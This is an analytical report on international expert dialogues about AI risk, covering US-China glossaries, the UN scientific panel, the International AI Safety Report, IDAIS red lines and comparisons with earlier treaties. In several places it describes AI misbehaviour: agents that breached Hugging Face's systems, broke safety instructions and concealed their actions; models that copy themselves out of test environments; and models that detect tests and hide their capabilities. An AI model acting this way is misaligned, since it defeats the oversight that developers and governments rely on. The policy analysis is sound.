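The teams first planned a single text. In Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), an interim report, the Chinese team explained that the experts had agreed to compile a "comprehensive AI terms and concepts manual" from both countries' official documents because the lack of common terms was hampering international talks. By February 2023 the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and they had reached a "joint interpretation" of 25, though it is unclear how much agreement that phrase implied. A year later, in Munich, they discussed the first six terms, including autonomous weapons and lethality.

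In August 2024 the American team published its own glossary. The Chinese counterpart, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 terms. Brookings (2024) explains that the teams wrote parallel glossaries to gain "a precise understanding of each other's intended meanings". The two texts share five main headings and mostly the same terms, so the teams had agreed on what to define, but they wrote separate definitions even for "artificial intelligence". The American team defines it as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. The Chinese definition covers theories and methods as well as working systems, so an agreement to restrict "AI" would cover more basic research under the Chinese wording.

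Parallel definitions have an advantage over a joint one because they show disagreements that negotiators could hide with vague wording if they had to agree on a single sentence. The teams probably also had little choice, since each relied heavily on its own government's documents, which it had no authority to rewrite. Many of the American definitions come from Pentagon publications, although Brookings presents none of them as official. The Chinese working group included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

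The entries on autonomous weapons show how far official positions shaped the glossaries. The American team copied the Pentagon's broad definition. The Chinese team quoted a paper that China submitted to the UN weapons talks in 2022. The quoted passage warns that general bans could undermine countries' legitimate defence and proposes prohibiting "unacceptable" weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, but it does not define an autonomous weapon.

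Unacceptable weapons have five characteristics, much like those in China's 2018 paper, while acceptable ones allow a human to intervene at any time. Some weapons fit neither category, such as a drone that reliably tells tanks from buses but that nobody can recall once the enemy jams its radio. The drone does not kill indiscriminately, so it lacks one of the five characteristics, but it is not acceptable either because a human cannot intervene while the radio is jammed.

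### Human control and loss of control

Both teams defined "meaningful human control", although the Chinese team noted that it is not an official military term. Under the American definition, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon, and the operators must be properly trained. The Chinese team understands the term to mean that humans confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes.

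An officer who sends a drone to hunt for tanks in a set area could satisfy the American definition, given good intelligence about the area and a well-tested drone. This would not meet the Chinese definition, because nobody confirms each strike. The Chinese experts were stricter on this term, which is surprising given their government's narrow definition of unacceptable weapons.

At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the teams shifted their focus from weapons to risks. They exchanged 20 risk-related terms, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added its nine definitions in March.

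Two of the American definitions set numerical thresholds. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An existential risk is defined the same way, but for the whole world. These thresholds are easy to apply but have strange results. Permanent harm to 80,000 people in Iceland would count as a catastrophe, but permanent harm to 200 million people in China would not, unless half of the country's infrastructure or livable environment also became unusable. Many writers also reserve "existential" for human extinction or a collapse without recovery, which is a much higher threshold than permanent harm to one person in five.

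In January 2026, Brookings added one more term, probably "loss of control", which the Chinese team had defined a few weeks earlier in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote it, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and started from the ordinary meaning of "control". Under his definition, an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The American definition covers only cases where humans are "unable to direct or oversee" a system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself.

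The word "or" makes the Chinese definition much broader, because a system can meet the definition while humans still have full power to stop the system. The Chinese text also lists a special form of loss of control, in which terrorists use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. The table applies both definitions, and the UN scientific panel's, to three cases.

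| Case | American team | Chinese team | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surveillance drone circles one truck to collect rewards, but its operators can switch it off | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| A model copies itself to outside servers and nobody can stop it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A terrorist learns to make nerve gas from a chatbot that its developer can still shut down | No | Yes | No |

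China and the United States agree on the case that worries AI researchers most. They disagree on whether "loss of control" includes ordinary malfunctions and misuse, which are much more common, so a promise to report every "loss of control" would oblige China to report far more than the United States.

Li also suggested borrowing from the law on when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it helps to plan or coordinate the group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it. It has "effective control" only if it directly orders the particular acts. If lawyers applied these tests to an AI system instead of an armed group, the officer with the drone would probably have overall control of it but not effective control of each strike. Diplomats could then choose between two existing standards, though the choice would still be political.

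### Lists of risks and the order of priorities

Experts find it easier to agree on a list of risks than on definitions. Between 2024 and 2025, Tsinghua CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates conflicts, held four meetings of Chinese and European experts. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts identified a common set of risks: technical weaknesses such as poisoned data, human ones such as automation bias, misjudgements in the field, and strategic instability. The set closely resembles UNIDIR's 2023 taxonomy. The participants also worked through a scenario in which military software mistakes a civilian ship for a hostile one and the countries involved have no standard procedure for contacting each other.

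Governments that share a list of risks still have to decide which to tackle first. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* compares three ways of ranking the causes of a military crisis involving AI. The usual one multiplies the probability of an event by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Governments could instead count the scenarios in which each kind of system might start a crisis, or begin with the systems closest to deployment. The choice of method can reverse the order. Ranking by readiness might put software that helps patrol boats identify ships first, while ranking by the severity of the outcome would put AI in nuclear early warning first.

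Sisson, who works at Brookings, sees no reason to think that any of these methods would reduce crises more than the others. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese team, replied in the same publication that existing risk ratings depend largely on subjective expert judgement. Sun, who has spent years in these talks, also doubted that even the best taxonomy would keep the peace without political trust.

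### What states told UNIDIR

In a closed meeting at the end of May 2024, UNIDIR asked delegates from selected UN member states, spanning every regional group, for their views on possible confidence-building measures for AI. The delegates scored each measure from 1 to 4 for both political acceptability and expected impact.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitments to write national AI strategies | 3.7 | 3.3 |
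| Unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular talks between armed forces about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreed principles for the uses of AI with the highest risks | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Exchanges between national experts on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| A new international mechanism for exchanges on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| A new UN group of governmental experts on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

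The delegates rated work on common terms in the middle for both usefulness and acceptability. They considered it more useful than unofficial exchanges but somewhat less acceptable, perhaps because experts who speak for a government can commit it to something. The comparison is inexact because the unofficial exchanges in the survey dealt with matters such as incident reporting and tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, rather than definitions. The delegates expected the most impact from agreed principles on high-risk uses, which come closest to actual limits.

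Puscas, who ran the project, describes the results as illustrative and warns that a larger group might have answered differently. Differences of one or two tenths of a point mean little in a survey like this. The low score for a new UN group is harder to dismiss, but it may reflect concern about adding more meetings rather than hostility to the subject. Small delegations struggle to staff existing meetings, and one participant wanted to avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions".

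Delegates at the workshop discussed whether definitions must come first. Some worried that the lack of a clear definition of AI could hold up further measures. Others answered that states had developed confidence-building measures for outer space without ever agreeing on what a space weapon is. The example is fair, but it concerns voluntary steps that require little of states. It does not show that states would accept binding limits on a weapon they had not defined.

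### Red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Brookings–Tsinghua participants are mostly specialists in strategy and law, while the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading computer scientists from China and the West. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, apparently the latest. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, took part in the Shanghai meeting.

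These scientists are closer to an epistemic community in Haas's sense than either team of strategists is. They share beliefs about how advanced AI could escape human control, and they want governments to act on those beliefs. In Beijing they proposed five red lines that no AI system should cross. The table paraphrases each red line and covers how someone might test it.

| An AI system should not | Can anyone test it? |
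|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Copying, yes, by giving a model the opportunity on a sealed network. Improvement is hard to separate from ordinary help with programming |
| Act to increase its power and influence unduly | Not without a standard for "unduly" |
| Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction | Partly, by comparing people who use the model with people who do not, but someone must decide how much help is substantial |
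| Be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | Partly, on simulated networks, but the scientists named no sum |
| Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines | Only with difficulty, because a model that is good at this may also pass the test |

The red lines are clear enough as warnings, but most of them, if used as treaty language, would leave a government free to decide that its own companies had complied. They contain no figures, whereas the blinding-laser ban set one for lost eyesight.

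They also mix rules about what a system can do with rules about what it does. A model that could attack a bank, but whose developer has trained it to refuse, would break a ban on the ability but would not break a ban on the behaviour until the training failed. In Shanghai, the scientists asked for verifiable red lines that reflect both a system's abilities and its tendency to use them. This was a sensible refinement, but it left others to set the thresholds.

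### Official talks between the United States and China

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This norm is voluntary, neither side can verify it, and it covers only part of the danger. If an AI system mistook glare for incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to decide believed the warning and retaliated, both governments would still have kept their commitment because a human made the decision.

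Members of the expert dialogue have suggested ways to build on the statement. Sun wants other nuclear powers to adopt it and experts to divide nuclear decision-making into steps and look for risks in each. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who contributed to Sisson's publication, proposes that each country also promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications.

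The official dialogue lapsed after Geneva. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart it when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, their officials discussed AI alongside trade. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) covers those talks from the American side. Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for incidents.

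The two governments used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese one uses "AI" in both places. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for all of AI. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so someone who read only the American text might think the channel covers only those systems. As with "cyber/ICT security" at the OSCE, the governments were able to agree despite using different terms because the agreement required so little of them.

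The word "incident" may cause more trouble, because neither announcement explains what counts as one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent narrowed it slightly in a speech on 10 November, when he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to "serious incidents", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But no public statement sets a threshold for an alert.

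If an American company found that a model had copied itself out of a test environment, and shut down the copies within an hour, Washington might reasonably decide that the incident was not serious because nobody was hurt. It would also have an incentive to decide this, since a warning would reveal a weakness in a leading American model. If Beijing learned of the incident later, it might suspect a cover-up. A government that wants to call can use a hotline without shared definitions, but a commitment to call even when it would rather not depends on both sides knowing which events qualify. Kahl has proposed that the two countries write a joint classification of failures and incidents, which would be a more practical use for a glossary than another definition of AI.

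China announced that the next exchange would take place "in" November 2026, and the United States announced that it would take place "by" then. Bessent expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, to advance the dialogue. He hoped that the two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the exchange took place.

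### Links between the unofficial and official talks

Members of the dialogue believe their work supports diplomacy. Sun describes Track 2 as a supplementary channel that builds expert consensus and "can eventually support official talks". On the Chinese side, at least, ideas could reach the government through CISS, which does research commissioned by ministries, including the foreign ministry. Some members of the CISS team have asked not to be named, which may mean they hold sensitive positions.

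The order of events offers some further support. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, called for stronger channels of communication about major AI incidents and for joint discussions of safety testing. By November the governments had announced stronger channels, and Bessent expected joint discussions of testing. But neither idea was new. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and UNIDIR had raised incident reporting with states in 2024. Officials who wanted a modest result for a summit could easily have thought of both without help.

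The wording of the official texts is evidence against a strong link between the glossaries and the negotiations. The United States chose the term "super intelligence", which neither the American glossary nor the Chinese list of 2024 defines. The scientists' dialogues match official language slightly better. Their Venice statement called AI safety a "global public good", a phrase the Chinese government also uses, but this does not show who took it from whom. In 1962, by contrast, the Soviet government adopted a specific device that Pugwash scientists had proposed months earlier.

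The best argument for the unofficial talks may be that they continued when the official ones did not. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had held nine rounds by February 2024 and 14 by June 2026, a period that included a change of American president and a two-year gap in government meetings. When officials returned to the subject, both countries had people who knew how the other side used its terms, though officials may not have consulted them.

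### Objections to the dialogues

One objection is that the participants represent few people besides themselves. The scientists who attend the safety dialogues tend to be those who already worry about extreme risks, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their field believes. The strategists come from only two countries. Delegates at UNIDIR's workshop warned that small groups develop local understandings of risk that others may later find "impossible" to adopt. Defenders can reply that a definition rejected by both the United States and China would be of limited use, even if many other states endorsed it. That is a good reason to start with those two countries, but it does little to justify leaving other states out later.

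A Chinese participant argues in an essay published by Tsinghua CISS that uncertainty about AI has turned risk assessment into "strategic gamesmanship". On this view, Americans make their companies indispensable to any solution when they emphasise existential risks from the most advanced models. Europeans talk about trustworthy AI, which suits their experience in regulation, and China calls AI a public good, which supports its demand that a few rich countries should not control the rules. If this is right, experts who define a risk are already negotiating about who will manage it, and shared understanding cannot be a neutral first stage. The glossaries partly support the argument, since both teams copied official positions. But the Chinese definition of meaningful human control was stricter than China's interests would suggest, so the experts were not simply repeating their governments' positions.

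Critics also fear that governments will talk about risks instead of limiting them. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September 2026, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, developing countries in particular have insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace a treaty. According to Puscas, Britain replied that such measures do not rule out a treaty and that a treaty would need them anyway.

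The objection is stronger for the weapons talks, where most governments wanted a treaty and the United States offered voluntary measures instead. It is weaker for the new dialogue between the United States and China, because the two countries were not negotiating any limits on AI that the dialogue could have displaced.

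## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Two bodies try to establish what scientists know about AI on behalf of many governments, and neither recommends policy. One produces the International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments commissioned in 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts. When the panel published its first report in July 2026, it described the work as an effort to "build a shared understanding of AI", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

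### From Bletchley to the 2026 edition

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks, and the summit commissioned a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The interim version, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared in May 2024. It credits more than 70 experts, including 32 nominated by countries, and makes no policy recommendations, as requested. The first full edition followed in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi.

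Nominees from about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but its writers decide the final content. No government can veto a sentence, whereas governments approve the IPCC's climate summaries line by line. This makes the work faster and allows the report to include findings that a government dislikes, but it also means that no government has committed itself to those findings. Time magazine reported that the United States, which had supported the 2025 edition, declined to back the 2026 one.

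*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between gathering evidence and forming a consensus. The Safety Report does the first by collecting studies and noting where scientists already agree. To form a consensus, experts would have to argue until they agreed or could state exactly how they differed. IPCC authors do this in repeated meetings. If they still disagree, they express the uncertainty on a fixed scale of likelihoods and publish dissenting comments. Bommasani, who contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to organise a similar process for AI.

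The Safety Report may also cite research that has not been peer reviewed, if the writers judge it original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. This allows it to cite very recent work, but readers have to trust the writers' judgement more. The range of contributors is some reassurance. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI could take over from humans, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. A finding that both can accept is more credible than one from scientists who share the same fears, although contributors do not necessarily endorse every line.

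The main categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) have hardly changed since 2024, but the scope has narrowed. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, while the 2026 edition concentrated on newer dangers from the most capable systems. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the report's conclusion that general-purpose AI systems are "already causing real-world harm".

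Experts' views on loss of control have changed less than the technology. In the 2025 edition, they broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause it but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. The 2026 edition again found that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but it noted progress towards them and reported that models more often recognised when they were being tested. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that Bengio, asked at the New Delhi summit what had changed in a year, pointed to agents, which are programs that can work for long periods, use the internet and hold access credentials with less human oversight.

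### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance at which the panel would present its findings. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality. They serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. In March 2026 they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

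The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, according to the UN meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert because of alleged links to state institutions, including a large state bank. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

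Governments had also disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments tend to trust a scientific body that responds to their concerns, but scientists are credible only if governments cannot tell them what to find. Developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

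Oweke took part in the dispute and is not neutral, but the argument is sound. A government that has approved a climate summary line by line cannot easily dismiss it later as somebody else's opinion. No government has approved the UN panel's findings in this way. But line-by-line approval would slow down AI reports, as it has slowed down the IPCC's.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
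|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | The chair recruits writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Review of the text | Government nominees, senior advisers and outside reviewers comment | Members review it themselves; wider consultation was to follow the first report |
| Approval by governments | None | None, and the UN does not review or approve the findings either |
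| Disagreement | The text describes the range of views | The text describes some disputes; members need not endorse every point |
| Frequency | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on particular subjects |

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) affirms its members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", presumably meaning "unanimous". Readers cannot tell which members disagreed or about what. At the February vote, Britain had urged the panel to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. The report gives the number of meetings but does not explain how members settled their disputes.

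### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

The two bodies worry about many of the same things but sort them differently.

| Subject | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm or commit a crime | No general definition; the July report emphasises malicious use by private actors and leaves out military uses |
| Malfunction | A separate category that includes unreliable systems and loss of control | No separate category; "alignment concerns" arise when AI's behaviour departs from human goals and values |
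| Loss of control | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system |
| Wider effects | "Systemic" risks, mainly to jobs and human autonomy | Separate findings on the economy, rights, culture and the environment |

Many of these differences are harmless. If a chatbot invents a drug dose, the Safety Report would call it a malfunction, while the UN panel attributes such errors to language models learning to write fluently more easily than they learn to be accurate. A health ministry could tell from either description what to watch for.

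The two definitions of loss of control would work differently in a treaty. Suppose an AI agent escapes the network its developer meant to confine it to, and engineers need three days to shut it down. The definition in the UN panel's September 2026 brief would probably cover those three days, because nobody could reliably constrain the agent. The Safety Report's definition would not cover them if the engineers could see from the start how to regain control. A duty to report every loss of control would be much more useful with the UN wording, because a warning to other governments may come too late once there is no clear way to regain control.

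The General Assembly also limited the panel to the "non-military domain". The panel therefore left out autonomous weapons, as well as malicious uses of biology and chemistry as far as they concern the military. Some of the gravest dangers in UNIDIR's taxonomy, such as an air-defence system that mistakes glare for a missile, are outside the panel's remit, so the UN's main scientific body on AI cannot help states reach a shared understanding of them.

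### A definition of AI without its makers

The panel defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from inputs how to generate outputs. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this with older definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision, which the Council of Europe borrowed for its convention, kept the objectives but no longer mentioned who defines them. The panel left out objectives and wrote that modern systems "learn from experience represented by data".

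A company might tune a chatbot to keep teenagers talking for as long as possible, and the chatbot might encourage one of them to stop seeing friends. The OECD's 2019 definition would prompt a regulator to ask who set the objective. The panel's wording makes it seem that the chatbot picked up the habit by itself. Salvaggio fears that policies based on the report will hide developers' responsibility in the same way.

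The criticism of the wording is fair, but it probably matters little in practice. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel states elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. A treaty can also define a technology in one article and assign responsibility for it in another. The Council of Europe's convention does this, and its definition of AI does not mention developers either. Salvaggio also traces the panel's wording to Bengio's concern with extreme risks, but the OECD had removed the reference to humans from its own definition almost three years earlier.

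### Agreement, disagreement and late evidence

The panel wrote its first report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Its members agreed that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and they found evidence that some agents already violate them. They also found that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

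*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion in which participants saw views on AI risks converging, partly because of the two reports. The reports are not independent, however, and some of the convergence comes from the same people repeating their conclusions. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. At least three other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran, contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, which the panel also cites for several of its main points.

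The panel described disagreement most clearly on economics. Some forecasters expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1 per cent in total over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold as wages collapse. The panel also reported a dispute over whether AI-enabled interference had affected recent elections. It did not give a comparable range of opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI, although the Safety Report had done so in 2025. It also said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the use of AI by terrorists or criminals to make biological or chemical weapons.

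Both bodies describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. In one test of whether AI can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. The panel warned that published results on AI's ability to do AI research were already out of date and should be treated as minimum estimates. A government that waited for a yearly report could be making rules for systems no longer in use.

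Some of the evidence may also be misleading. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and largely decide which results to show governments. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, or hide what it can do.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators faced a version of this dilemma in 1987, so they set moderate limits and arranged to review them. Governments could do the same for AI, but they would need more frequent reviews and access to information that companies now keep private.

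*How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, endorsed dividing the work between a slower UN process to build agreement among governments and a separate body to report quickly on extreme risks. The existing arrangement resembles this only on paper. The UN panel works at about the same speed as the Safety Report, and neither gives governments the chance to negotiate findings that would then be hard for them to disown.

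### Agreement on what to study

Experts who disagree about the size of a danger can still agree on what research it calls for. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting on priorities for AI safety research, the second of its kind. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July as the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

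The priorities fall into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate area in 2026, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. On loss of control, the experts asked for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, secure access for independent evaluators, and red lines clear enough to apply in practice. They also wanted ways to check the AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI systems.

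One researcher might put the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent and another at 30 per cent, and both could want a test that models cannot detect. The first would expect it to show that the fear was exaggerated, and the second that it was justified. According to the paper, companies and countries can agree on research priorities and share much of what researchers learn with little or no loss of competitive advantage. That probably explains why rivals could sign up to the same list, but it also means the list is limited as evidence of wider agreement. China and the United States may both want better red lines without accepting the same ones, and companies might not stop at them.

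The document is presented as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Still, it concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. For image-based abuse, for example, it describes the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacles as limited adoption and a lack of common standards. More agreement among scientists would do little to remove those obstacles.

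### The Geneva Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the panel published its report. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports 163 national delegations, which would leave about 30 members absent. The United States took part despite having voted against the panel, but only at working level. Its representative, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline.

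Governments were most interested in the unequal distribution of AI. In consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, and that most countries cannot assess the most capable models themselves.

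Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the dialogue, told Kawamori in a UN News interview, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, that developing countries worry they may never catch up. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also describes the meeting as a discussion of risks from the widening technological gap. Many delegations, then, were mainly worried about not having enough AI. This concern is legitimate, but a treaty addressing it would focus on sharing computers, data and skills, and would do little to stop a dangerous system.

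The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary but no commitments. The co-chairs reported emerging agreement on narrowing the AI divide, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. Guterres repeated a call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the dialogue's mandate excludes. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has authorised no later sessions, although the panel's members serve until February 2029.

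Governments made firmer commitments elsewhere that summer. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. At a meeting in Washington in June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement that favoured economic growth through AI. Both initiatives were mainly about access, trade and development, and neither required participants to agree on how dangerous AI is.

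### Defining a risk from a real event

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first brief, released on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as humans' inability to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own.

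Researchers had long argued that loss of control requires three conditions: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a system outside the laboratory. Diplomats who had regarded loss of control as speculation could now discuss a specific event, much as the Antarctic ozone hole had given an abstract theory a visible example.

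The panel drew two lessons from the incident. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities. The more worrying one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. The two lessons call for different responses, because better security might have prevented this breach but may not hold against agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel's definition covers both problems because it names no cause.

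The panel also concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people can reliably control today's AI agents, let alone more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. It warned that a local failure could spread across borders and, although confined to non-military subjects, suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It pointed to possible models in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where people learned to manage serious risks through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards.

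A single incident is a narrow basis for general conclusions, though the panel also drew on wider research. The brief came out quickly, as an advance unedited version, and Oweke had pointed out in June that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. But waiting for the next annual report would have delayed the findings until about May 2027.

Four days after the panel published the brief, the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents. They had been discussing AI for months, so the brief is unlikely to have prompted the announcement. The panel's definition could help them decide what counts as an incident. They would still have to agree on how long an agent must be out of control, or how much damage it must do, before one country has to contact the other.

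## What separates the cases that led to treaties from those that did not

Experts agreed on something in all eight cases, but only some of their agreements led to treaties. The table compares the cases on the features most likely to explain the difference. Nuclear weapons and the environment take up several rows because each had more than one outcome. The "Years" column gives the time from the main expert agreement to the instrument that followed. For the American and Chinese dialogue, that instrument is the incident channel announced in September 2026.

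| Case | Experts | What they agreed on | Question | Could others check compliance? | Cost to leading powers | Decision rule | Years | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Scientists from 12 states | Nothing showed control to be impossible | Broad | Only by inspection | High: the bomb, or the chance to build it | Security Council veto | – | No treaty |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Scientists from 8 states | How to detect tests | Narrow | Mostly, from outside | Low | All three negotiating powers | 5 | Yes |
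| Complete test ban, 1996 | Scientists named by governments | Design of a detection network | Narrow | Yes | Medium: no more tests | Consensus, then a UN vote | About 1 | Not in force |
| Ozone, 1987 | Atmospheric scientists | How CFCs could destroy ozone | Narrow | Yes, few producers | Low | A majority can tighten limits | 1 | Yes |
| Climate, 1992 | IPCC | Emissions would warm the Earth | Broad | Partly, through national reports | High for real cuts | Consensus in practice | 2 | Yes, with weak duties |
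| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Doctors, laser specialists, officers, lawyers | What lasers do to eyes | Narrow | No | Low | Consensus | 4 | Yes |
| State conduct in cyberspace | Experts named by 15 to 25 states | International law applies | Broad | Rarely | High | Consensus | 2 | No, voluntary norms |
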